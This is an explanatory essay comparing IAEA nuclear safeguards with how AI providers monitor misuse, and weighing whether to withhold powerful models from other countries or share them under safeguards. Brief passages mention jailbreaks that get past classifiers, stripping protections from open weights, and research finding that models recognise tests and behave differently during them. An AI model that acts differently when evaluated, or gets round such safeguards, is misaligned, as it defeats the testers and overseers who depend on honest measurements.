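# Is AI misuse harder to monitor than nuclear enrichment, and what follows for sharing powerful models abroad?

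## How enrichment and AI use are each monitored

Uranium enrichment and advanced artificial intelligence are both dual-use technologies, meaning that the same plant or software can serve peaceful or destructive ends. Under a system set up decades ago, most countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, and its inspectors check the declarations. AI has no equivalent system. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and that Sam Altman, who heads the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the US nuclear regulator. Monitoring matters when a country whose companies build the most powerful models decides whether other countries may use them and on what terms, because that decision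 depends partly on whether anyone would notice a recipient using them for harm.

### What an enrichment plant does

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5% uranium-235, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapons-grade uranium contains more than 90%, according to the New Mexico Bureau of Geology and Mineral Resources' *Uranium Enrichment*.

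Most plants today enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. Uranium-238 is about one percent heavier than uranium-235, so it drifts towards the wall, and two streams leave the machine, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted. Because a single centrifuge achieves little, operators link many of them into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment level and in parallel to raise the quantity.

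A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for weapons. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain that the switch is quick because each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush out in less than an hour. Even with first-generation machines, the gas needs to pass through just 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons levels. An operator can feed the plant's own reactor-grade product back in at the start and begin making highly enriched uranium within days. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough for dozens of weapons a year.

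Enriching uranium to 4% for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of the seven would have to remove about 825 heavier atoms to reach 4%, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. By that measure, reaching 4% takes roughly three quarters of the total effort, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 in the first step and 0.7% in the second. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101* makes the same point without the arithmetic, saying that a stockpile of reactor fuel shortens the path to a bomb.

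### Declaring and checking

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are declarations, measurements and inspections that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they use nuclear technology only as agreed. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for safeguards agreements. Under it, the state divides its facilities into zones and keeps a material balance for each one, comparing the nuclear material that entered and left with what is still there. The state reports the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors audit the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA compares the procedure to a bank audit.

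For each zone, the inspectors calculate how much material they cannot account for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. The agreement's stated aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material needed to make a bomb. Wood and colleagues stress that safeguards do not stop a state from converting a plant. They are meant to alert other governments early enough to act, which is difficult if conversion takes only days.

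States agreed to limited inspections. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and must get the state's consent to the inspectors it sends. AI companies and their customers are now arguing over much the same terms.

### Weights, training and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. In training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

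Running the finished model is separate from training it. A computer uses the model's weights to work out an answer to each request. This also requires chips, but a single user needs far fewer than it took to train the model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer.

Training an AI model looks more like enrichment than running one does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases his case for nuclear-style institutions on this likeness, because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure and chips from a handful of suppliers. Misuse, however, mostly happens when somebody runs a model, and an inspector could count every chip in a training centre without learning what users later asked the model to do.

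### What a provider sees

Most people who use a powerful model have hosted access, which means they send requests to computers that the provider runs and never hold the model's weights. Because the provider's systems process every request and answer, the provider can log them, refuse requests, and screen both with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that judge whether text is harmful. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of developers' use of its models for up to 30 days. These logs may include the requests, the answers and the classifiers' results, but they don't record what the user did with the answers afterwards.

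Misuse here means the use of a model to cause serious harm, by a private user or by a state. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an OpenAI manager's example of misuse by a private user. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a person hired to test the company's defences, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack. In the case of a state, a government agency could take a model that businesses use to draft mass emails and have it write disinformation for a network of automated accounts. Klyman and Piliero pair these two uses to show that no separate "mode" divides peaceful AI from harmful AI. A state is also harder to investigate than a lone hacker, since it may control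 the customer's account, the local law and the site where the computers are kept.

The cyberattack example shows why providers want to store requests temporarily. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so it isn't enough to check each exchange and then discard it. The company reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through stolen customer credentials. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of at least 30 days' storage for the company's strongest models, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

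Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers objected, and both companies have been looking for ways to watch for misuse without keeping the text themselves. Under Anthropic's new scheme, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems search them for suspicious patterns. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the company learns the category and severity of an alert but sees the text behind it only if the customer chooses to share it.

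How much a provider can see of its users' activity depends on the contract. Its staff may be able to read whole conversations or may receive little more than a label. Anthropic's scheme also sends its alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. That suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it is a much weaker check when the customer itself, which could be a government agency, is misusing the model.

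### Three ways of sharing a model abroad

A country or company that lets foreigners use its model can host it at home, host it in the recipient's country, or release the weights. This choice determines who holds the evidence of misuse and who can act on it.

| Way of sharing | Who holds the logs | Who can refuse a request | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted from the provider's own country | The provider, unless the contract leaves them with the customer | The provider | The provider |
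| Run by the provider in a data centre in the recipient country | The provider or the customer, depending on the contract and local terms | The provider, while it controls the machines | The provider; the recipient state can also close the site |
| Weights handed over or published | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep any | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

Hosting a model in the recipient country can leave fewer records for monitoring misuse, even when the provider still runs the model. OpenAI offers to process requests inside the United Arab Emirates, for example, but a customer who wants this must first adopt one of two settings that keep nearly all requests and answers out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Automated checks on each exchange continue, and OpenAI may still hold account and usage data outside the country, but investigators lose the stored text that would let them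 connect requests made on different days. The host government can also limit the provider's control. It can shut a data centre on its territory, and if it managed to seize the model's weights, it could run the model without the provider.

Once a developer has handed over a model's weights, it can no longer see the requests made to the model or shut off access. A contract can forbid a named recipient to misuse the weights, but the developer would have to learn of a breach by other means. If the developer publishes the weights, it has no named recipient to hold to such a contract. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that open-weight models "come with no undo button", because anyone can copy them indefinitely and users can remove their protections through further training at little cost.

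### Two detection tasks

The IAEA assesses the "correctness and completeness" of what a state declares. Inspectors check correctness by confirming that declared material is where the state says it is and still in peaceful use, and completeness by looking for material and activities that the state did not declare. The question of whether AI misuse is harder to monitor than enrichment combines these two tasks, which inspectors keep separate.

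The standard agreement mainly equips inspectors to check that a state's declarations are correct. To look for undeclared activity, they rely on a supplement called the Additional Protocol, which gives them access to every part of a state's nuclear industry from the mines onwards, including any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice or less, and lets them take environmental samples elsewhere. Even with these powers, the search is slow. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 61 states with both agreements in force, it could conclude this only for declared material. A year later the figures were 75 and 63, according to the European External Action Service's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

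Iran has defeated both checks for undeclared sites and checks on declared material. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s and never reported. In 2025, inspectors could not verify the highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared, which the EU attributed to Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

The AI equivalent of checking declared nuclear material is catching misuse of a model that a known provider hosts or shares on known terms. The equivalent of finding a secret enrichment plant is finding use that no provider can observe, whether of a model downloaded to a private machine, a stolen copy, or a model trained in secret. Such models may be powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading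 proprietary ones.

A declared enrichment plant is more fairly compared with a hosted AI model, and a hidden plant with a private copy of a model, though neither pair matches exactly. Comparing sealed cylinders of declared uranium with an anonymous user of a downloaded model makes enrichment look far easier to monitor, because it sets the easier nuclear case against the harder AI one. At a declared plant, an independent agency looks for missing kilograms of uranium, whereas an AI provider monitors its own paying customers and has to judge what a piece of text is for. A hidden enrichment plant is a large undertaking, usually a state's, yet Iran's centrifuge programme ran in secret for about 15 years before outsiders exposed it in 2002, as Wood and colleagues recount. A private copy of a model may need only one person and some rented chips. A model's owner can make its use harder to monitor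 in an afternoon by publishing the weights, which lets others run private copies.

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Some would withhold the most powerful models from other countries because they think nobody could catch enough of the misuse in time. Belfield would share access under rules like those for nuclear technology, with an international agency checking how countries regulate AI and only those that comply getting advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps, and want governments to agree on limits to their own use of a technology they cannot contain.

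## The case for withholding powerful models

Some people want to keep the most powerful AI models under domestic control because software has no counterpart to the physical facts that make nuclear inspection possible. They argue that if a government cannot monitor how recipients use a model, it has to be careful about who receives one.

### The argument in steps

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce. A government that wants the uranium has to run an enrichment plant or find a supplier that does. Misusing a model for a cyberattack, by contrast, takes almost nothing beyond access to the model. Making a biological weapon would still take pathogens, equipment and laboratory skill, so the model would remove only some of the obstacles.

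Nuclear inspectors draw up a material balance, which shows a shortage if someone has taken uranium. A similar count would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original file in place. The developer may still notice the transfer as it happens or find traces of it in network records.

A dangerous request can also look like ordinary work. An instrument can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%, whatever its owner says it is for, but there is no equally reliable way to distinguish an attacker's question about a software flaw from a hired tester's.

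A supplier who catches a customer diverting reactor fuel can stop further deliveries, but a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer cut off access to them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares publication to printing a bioweapon "cookbook", which becomes "irreversibly proliferated" once it is public.

So the owner of a powerful model has to prevent misuse before release, by denying access, because inspection cannot prevent it afterwards. This last step needs more support than the others. Poor monitoring favours denying access only if denial works better, which depends on whether the owner can protect the weights from theft and whether the people it refuses can get a similar model elsewhere.

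### Who draws the conclusion

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) make the fullest case for nonproliferation. Their case rests partly on computing hardware, which is scarce and which governments can still count. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests, and they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Under their proposal, developers would also guard their models' weights, and an international agreement would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

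*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for keeping dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It advises the superpowers against trying to be the only state with capable AI, and expects rivals to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Under its proposals, a virologist who proved her identity and her need could use capabilities that a provider hides from anonymous accounts. The paper gives no argument for withholding a model from countries like Brazil or India, so a government that wanted to do so would need a further one.

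Two papers from 2026 support the claim about measurement but don't recommend withholding models. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while "AI capabilities have no equivalent." Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt might bring it out. Some models can also recognise a test, with up to 80% accuracy in research that Rost cites, and behave differently during it. A tester might need to be as capable as the advanced model being tested, whereas an inspector with a radiation detector doesn't need to be as clever as the people who built the plant. Rost concludes that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form without the measurements it depends on.

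Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example of such measurements. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system might do before it happens, and they want AI researchers to help invent one.

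Both papers are about what a system can do, and Fujimoto and Benz write specifically about military systems. Neither shows that a provider would fail to notice misuse by its own customers. A company that hosts a model can read what people ask it without measuring everything the model could do. The papers matter most for copies that run where the developer can't monitor them, because a guarantee about the model itself would be most useful there.

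### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, the US government added model weights to its export controls, which limit who abroad may receive a technology. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presented the new rules, usually called the AI Diffusion Framework. The bureau warned that easier access to better models would help malicious actors develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. It did not compare AI with nuclear inspection, which is part of the full argument for withholding models.

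Much of the framework dealt with chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the bureau treated computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Officials could at least count operations, even though the total is a weak indicator of what a particular model can do in biology or hacking.

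Sending controlled weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence. According to the National Law Review, officials would have presumed approval for a group of allied countries and denial everywhere else. The bureau extended the control to some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

The exemptions were wide:

- Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could export weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. An American company could therefore still put its model in many foreign data centres, subject to security conditions on storage.
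- Open-weight models were free of controls, because US export rules do not cover published software. A model that somebody built from one stayed free too, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation behind the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.
- A closed model escaped control if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had passed the 10^26 threshold.

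If a company finished a closed model in January and a foreign laboratory published a stronger one in June, the January model would no longer need a licence, because anyone could already get a better model. The bureau had in effect accepted that a control on a model's weights lasts only while that model is stronger than any published one.

The exemption for published weights is harder to reconcile with the case for denial. A developer outside the group of exempt companies would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to one customer, but the rules would no longer have covered the model if the developer had published its weights for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower.

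Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework, but that month the new administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Industry and allied governments had protested against the framework. The formal repeal came a year and a half later in the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the repeal abolished the separate export category for model weights. The framework's history shows that a control on weights can be drafted and that allies may resent the wider package, but it does not show whether such a control would keep a model from people who would misuse it.

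### When access at home counts as an export

If an American company lets a foreign national see or use controlled technology inside the United States, the law may treat this as an export, called a "deemed export". According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the rules count as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, along with organisations not incorporated in the country. An Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco could therefore need a licence to work on a model that her American colleague can use without one.

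The AI Diffusion Framework softened the rule for model weights by exempting permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or allied countries. This mattered to American AI companies because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of them, and removing those researchers would send their talent abroad.

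The rule can also apply to people who use a model without having access to its weights, as happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that checking who logs in isn't enough, because a sales platform or coding tool may automatically send requests to the model on behalf of a foreign employee, which could also count as a deemed export.

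Refusing people by nationality still requires monitoring, which complicates the claim that denial can do what inspection cannot. The provider no longer has to judge whether a question about a software flaw is innocent, but it has to know who is behind each request, including requests passed on by other software. Nationality is also a crude guide to intent, so the rule would exclude some foreign researchers with good reasons for access and admit some citizens with bad ones.

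### The encryption precedent

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, objects that controls on software and data have historically "fared far worse" than controls on physical goods. One reason is that border officers can open a shipment and look for controlled chips but cannot do the same with something that has no physical form, as CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* points out.

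The best-known precedent is encryption, the scrambling of data so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as it did weapons, and even showing the source code to a foreign national counted as an export. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls how little this achieved. About 25 years ago, he ordered OpenBSD, a free operating system, to his home in Sri Lanka. It came with a T-shirt that had the complete source code of an encryption program printed on the back. Programmers had written that code in Germany, where the American rules didn't apply. Weeraman argues that because foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere, the controls restricted only American vendors and their overseas customers.

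Weeraman supported the campaign against the controls, and he doesn't settle whether they delayed anyone before good foreign encryption existed. He does explain that they eventually failed because a small group of programmers in any country could write strong encryption, and anyone could copy it.

The lawsuits of the 1990s settled that governments can control code that has no physical form, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution is a separate question, which *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers unresolved. Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer.

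### Guarding the weights

The natural reply to Sherman is that frontier models are much harder to reproduce than encryption software, because training one costs more than any small group of volunteers could afford. A few companies hold the weights of the strongest closed models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* points out that these companies can offer hosted access instead of downloadable copies.

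The reply works well against independent foreign production, the first half of the encryption problem, at least where no foreign developer has caught up. It works against copying only if the companies can keep thieves out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND sorted protections for weights into five security levels. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

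Hendrycks and colleagues would accept security near the middle of that scale. They want companies to be able to resist well-resourced terrorist organisations and employees who might leak weights for ideological reasons, but they call security against a superpower "implausible". In 2025 they thought a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Closing every such route could take years of extreme focus. A company might lose many of its foreign researchers and have to move its remaining staff to an isolated site, and rivals could see the effort as preparation for a bid for dominance.

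On that assessment, guarding a model's weights could keep the model from a terrorist group or a small state with modest cyber forces. It would be a poor defence against China or Russia, whose intelligence services could try to steal models that American law forbids companies to send them. A broad ban would most reliably affect the middle powers and ordinary foreign businesses that obey the rules, although theirs is not the misuse it is meant to prevent.

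## The case for sharing models under safeguards

A government can offer a powerful model on the condition that the recipient promises not to misuse it and lets someone check. The United States tried this with nuclear technology starting in 1953, and several AI proposals are openly based on that arrangement.

### The nuclear bargain

Washington's first idea, the Baruch Plan of 1946, was more ambitious. Countries would have handed nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and one concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up.

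In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed helping countries with civilian nuclear technology if they accepted outside oversight and limits on weapons work. The IAEA, founded in 1957, took on both the assistance and the oversight. Belfield quotes its statute, which requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure "so far as it is able" that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. The programme also served American interests, since a country that bought its reactor from the United States was less likely to turn to the Soviet Union.

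The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the trade a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted continuing IAEA inspections. In return they got cooperation on civilian nuclear power, and some assurance that their neighbours were under the same obligation. The countries that had already tested a bomb promised to keep weapons technology to themselves and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. They kept their arsenals and faced fewer new nuclear rivals.

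In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, while 32 operate nuclear power plants, according to the think tank CNAS (2024). Those figures are the strongest evidence for the bargain, but access to reactors doesn't fully explain them. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that most countries stayed out because they decided a bomb would do them more harm than good. American and Soviet protection made a bomb less useful to them, and export controls, sanctions and the threat of air strikes made building one harder and riskier. He compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, since several countries with active weapons programmes, including India and Pakistan, never signed it. Governments that kept their promise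 often stood to lose a military ally as well as a fuel supplier if they broke it, and an AI company can't offer military protection.

### Chips, alliances and audits

The fullest AI version comes from Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a club of states, with the United States and its democratic allies at its core, whose members make three commitments:

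- They regulate the most advanced AI on their own territory. A model without dangerous capabilities stays outside the scheme, and governments find the developers that matter by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.
- They share the benefits, especially with poorer countries. Recipients could choose between subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, help with adapting them to local needs, training for their own experts, and cash.
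- They prevent outsiders from undercutting the club, by controlling exports of chips, restricting cloud computing and protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft.

The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe acknowledges that a country could collect its chips and weights and then leave. He therefore wants sharing arrangements that still work if a recipient defects, and says the scheme's viability may depend on designing them.

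Belfield proposes four institutions that overlap with this plan. National rules would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor those rules while also promoting access, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same role as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. The United States and its allies would also run a joint project with private companies to train frontier models.

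Belfield argues that chips give more leverage than nuclear equipment. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that hoards them and then breaks the agreement soon falls behind. Belfield expects the first version to consist of American allies, without China, and thinks it could take decades to build. The IAEA took until the early 1970s to agree on its model for inspections.

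Both plans control who can train a frontier model. That would help against a country that accepted the terms and then secretly trained a dangerous model, but much less against one that misused a model it had received legitimately.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares his proposal to Atoms for Peace. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to a widening group of countries that support the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. Unlike in Atoms for Peace, recipients would mainly give political alignment in return. Inspectors have no test for that alignment comparable to counting uranium cylinders, so Amodei's offer resembles the Cold War alliances more than it resembles the IAEA.

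Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, audits could cover the supplier as well as the recipient, whereas the nuclear treaty never required audits of the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

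### Sharing use and keeping the weights

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposes hosted access as a safety measure. Users get a model's useful capabilities, while the developer restricts the dangerous ones and keeps the weights.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade AI benefits for restraint, lists the terms a supplier can adjust. The supplier could share a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a system one to three generations behind its best. It could also filter the model's answers, monitor use constantly or only through occasional audits, limit how many copies run at once, and cut the recipient off at any time.

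Nuclear suppliers have long sold products without teaching customers to make them, much as hosted access does with AI models. Most countries with reactors buy enriched fuel and never learn to enrich uranium. Some enrichment plants even run on centrifuges that their operators can't open. A European joint venture has supplied centrifuges to plants in France and the United States on these "black box" terms, so the operators can sell enriched uranium without learning how to build the machines.

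However, the comparison fails in several places. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% can't explode like a bomb, and turning it into weapons material takes an enrichment plant. A hosted model may still have dangerous abilities that only its training and a set of classifiers keep from users. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these protections, can use those abilities without equipment comparable to an enrichment plant.

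Access to a strong model can also help a customer build its own. A customer who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train a weaker one, a technique called distillation, and so gain part of what the supplier meant to keep. Running a reactor on imported fuel, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about the centrifuges used to enrich it.

Hosted access gives the supplier more control than fuel does in two other ways, and recipients have reason to dislike both. A provider can close an account in seconds, and the recipient can't stockpile answers to questions it hasn't thought of yet, whereas a newly refuelled reactor can run for a year or more whatever its supplier decides. The provider may also be able to read the requests, so an AI company that hosts a model for a foreign ministry could learn what the ministry is worried about, while a fuel company doesn't find out what a country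 does with its electricity.

### What happened with CIRUS

Critics of sharing point out that India used civilian help to make its first bomb. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised both suppliers that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes. The deal predated the IAEA, and no inspectors checked that India kept the promise.

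CIRUS gave India a way to make a bomb without enriching uranium. Its heavy water absorbed so few neutrons that the reactor could run on natural uranium, which India could produce itself. As the reactor ran, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium. India built its own plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and in May 1974 it set off a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. India claimed it had kept its word because the device was a "peaceful nuclear explosive".

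The deal made this possible because its promise left room for argument about whether an explosion could be peaceful, and because the suppliers had no right to check what happened to the spent fuel. A licence that gives a government a model's weights for "lawful purposes" would have the same two faults. Hosted access would let the provider check how the model was used, if it kept useful logs, but the agreement would still need a definition of misuse that the recipient could not reinterpret later.

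After India's nuclear test, Canada cut off its nuclear cooperation with the country, and the exporting countries tightened their rules. They drew up a "trigger list" of items that a supplier could export only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. The CIA thought ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. According to Robichaud, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired them after India's test, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

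Defenders of the bargain can fairly say that the suppliers learned from CIRUS, but they learned too late to affect India, which kept the plutonium and the expertise. A recipient that copied a model's weights before the rules tightened would likewise keep its advantage, at least until newer models overtook the one it had copied.

### Whether civilian aid spreads weapons

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme, and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid trains engineers and pays for facilities, which makes a bomb cheaper to build if the government later wants one.

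The statistics may also reflect causation in the other direction, because a government already considering a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian agreements. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig argues that sensitive assistance, such as help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants, matters more than ordinary aid. Nicholas Miller concludes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that people overstate the link between nuclear power and weapons. A power programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but it also attracts scrutiny and gives the government more to lose if sanctions cut off its fuel.

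Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann counted aid agreements and Miller studied energy programmes. Even on Fuhrmann's account, most agreements did not lead to a bomb, since only ten countries have ever built one. This is only partly reassuring, because a few failures that end in a nuclear weapon can outweigh hundreds of successes.

This research is a reason to separate help with using an AI model from help with building one. O'Keefe's list of benefits contains both. Subsidised access to a hosted model teaches a country fairly little about making its own, while training its engineers and supplying it with chips comes closer to the kind of aid that worries Fuhrmann. Miller's point about sanctions suggests a reason to share anyway. A country whose hospitals and tax office depend on a foreign model has a strong motive to keep its supplier satisfied. But dependence deters breaches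 only if the supplier can detect them, and a government may not know of one by a criminal inside its borders.

### Stricter terms in 2009

Later agreements required more of recipients than Canada had required of India. In 2009, the United States signed one with the United Arab Emirates that supporters call the "gold standard". The Emirates accepted a binding ban on enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on their territory. They also agreed to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors look for undeclared activity. In exchange, they could import American nuclear material and equipment. A South Korean company has since built four reactors there.

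The ban on enrichment makes a bomb harder to build and also makes monitoring easier. Inspectors at a legal enrichment plant have to establish that nobody has diverted or over-enriched the uranium. In a country that has renounced enrichment, any enrichment plant they find is proof of a violation, whatever its purpose.

An equivalent deal for AI might give a country hosted access, perhaps through a data centre on its own soil, if it agreed not to train models above a certain size or hold the weights of the strongest ones. Verifying such a promise would be a separate problem. The country would also have to give up more than the Emirates did in 2009. They had no enrichment plant to close when they signed, but today they train their own AI models, as do many of the countries a supplier would most want to include. Few governments have since accepted the same binding ban on enrichment, which suggests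 that a stricter ban would be hard to negotiate.

### A line between safe and dangerous

Trading access for restraint requires both sides to know what the recipient must not do. In a series for the blog *The Next Frontier*, Hatz and a co-author object that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, and that it is currently very hard to verify that an advanced system is safe. O'Keefe concedes part of this, noting that highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses while AI models have a great many.

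The series proposes "if-then commitments" as one answer. Governments and developers would agree in advance on capability thresholds, and development could continue until a test showed that a model had crossed one. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, its developer would have to hold it back until adequate protections were in place. The agreement would cover what a model can do, regardless of which chips it was trained on, and countries outside the chip-making alliance could help set the thresholds.

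Nuclear thresholds are partly a matter of convention too. The IAEA treats uranium as highly enriched from 20%, although the metal doesn't change abruptly at that point. The threshold works because inspectors can measure enrichment. Negotiators could also agree on a threshold for AI, but given the limits of testing that Rost describes, if-then commitments would catch some dangerous models and miss others. A country that wanted to cheat would also have an incentive to test badly.

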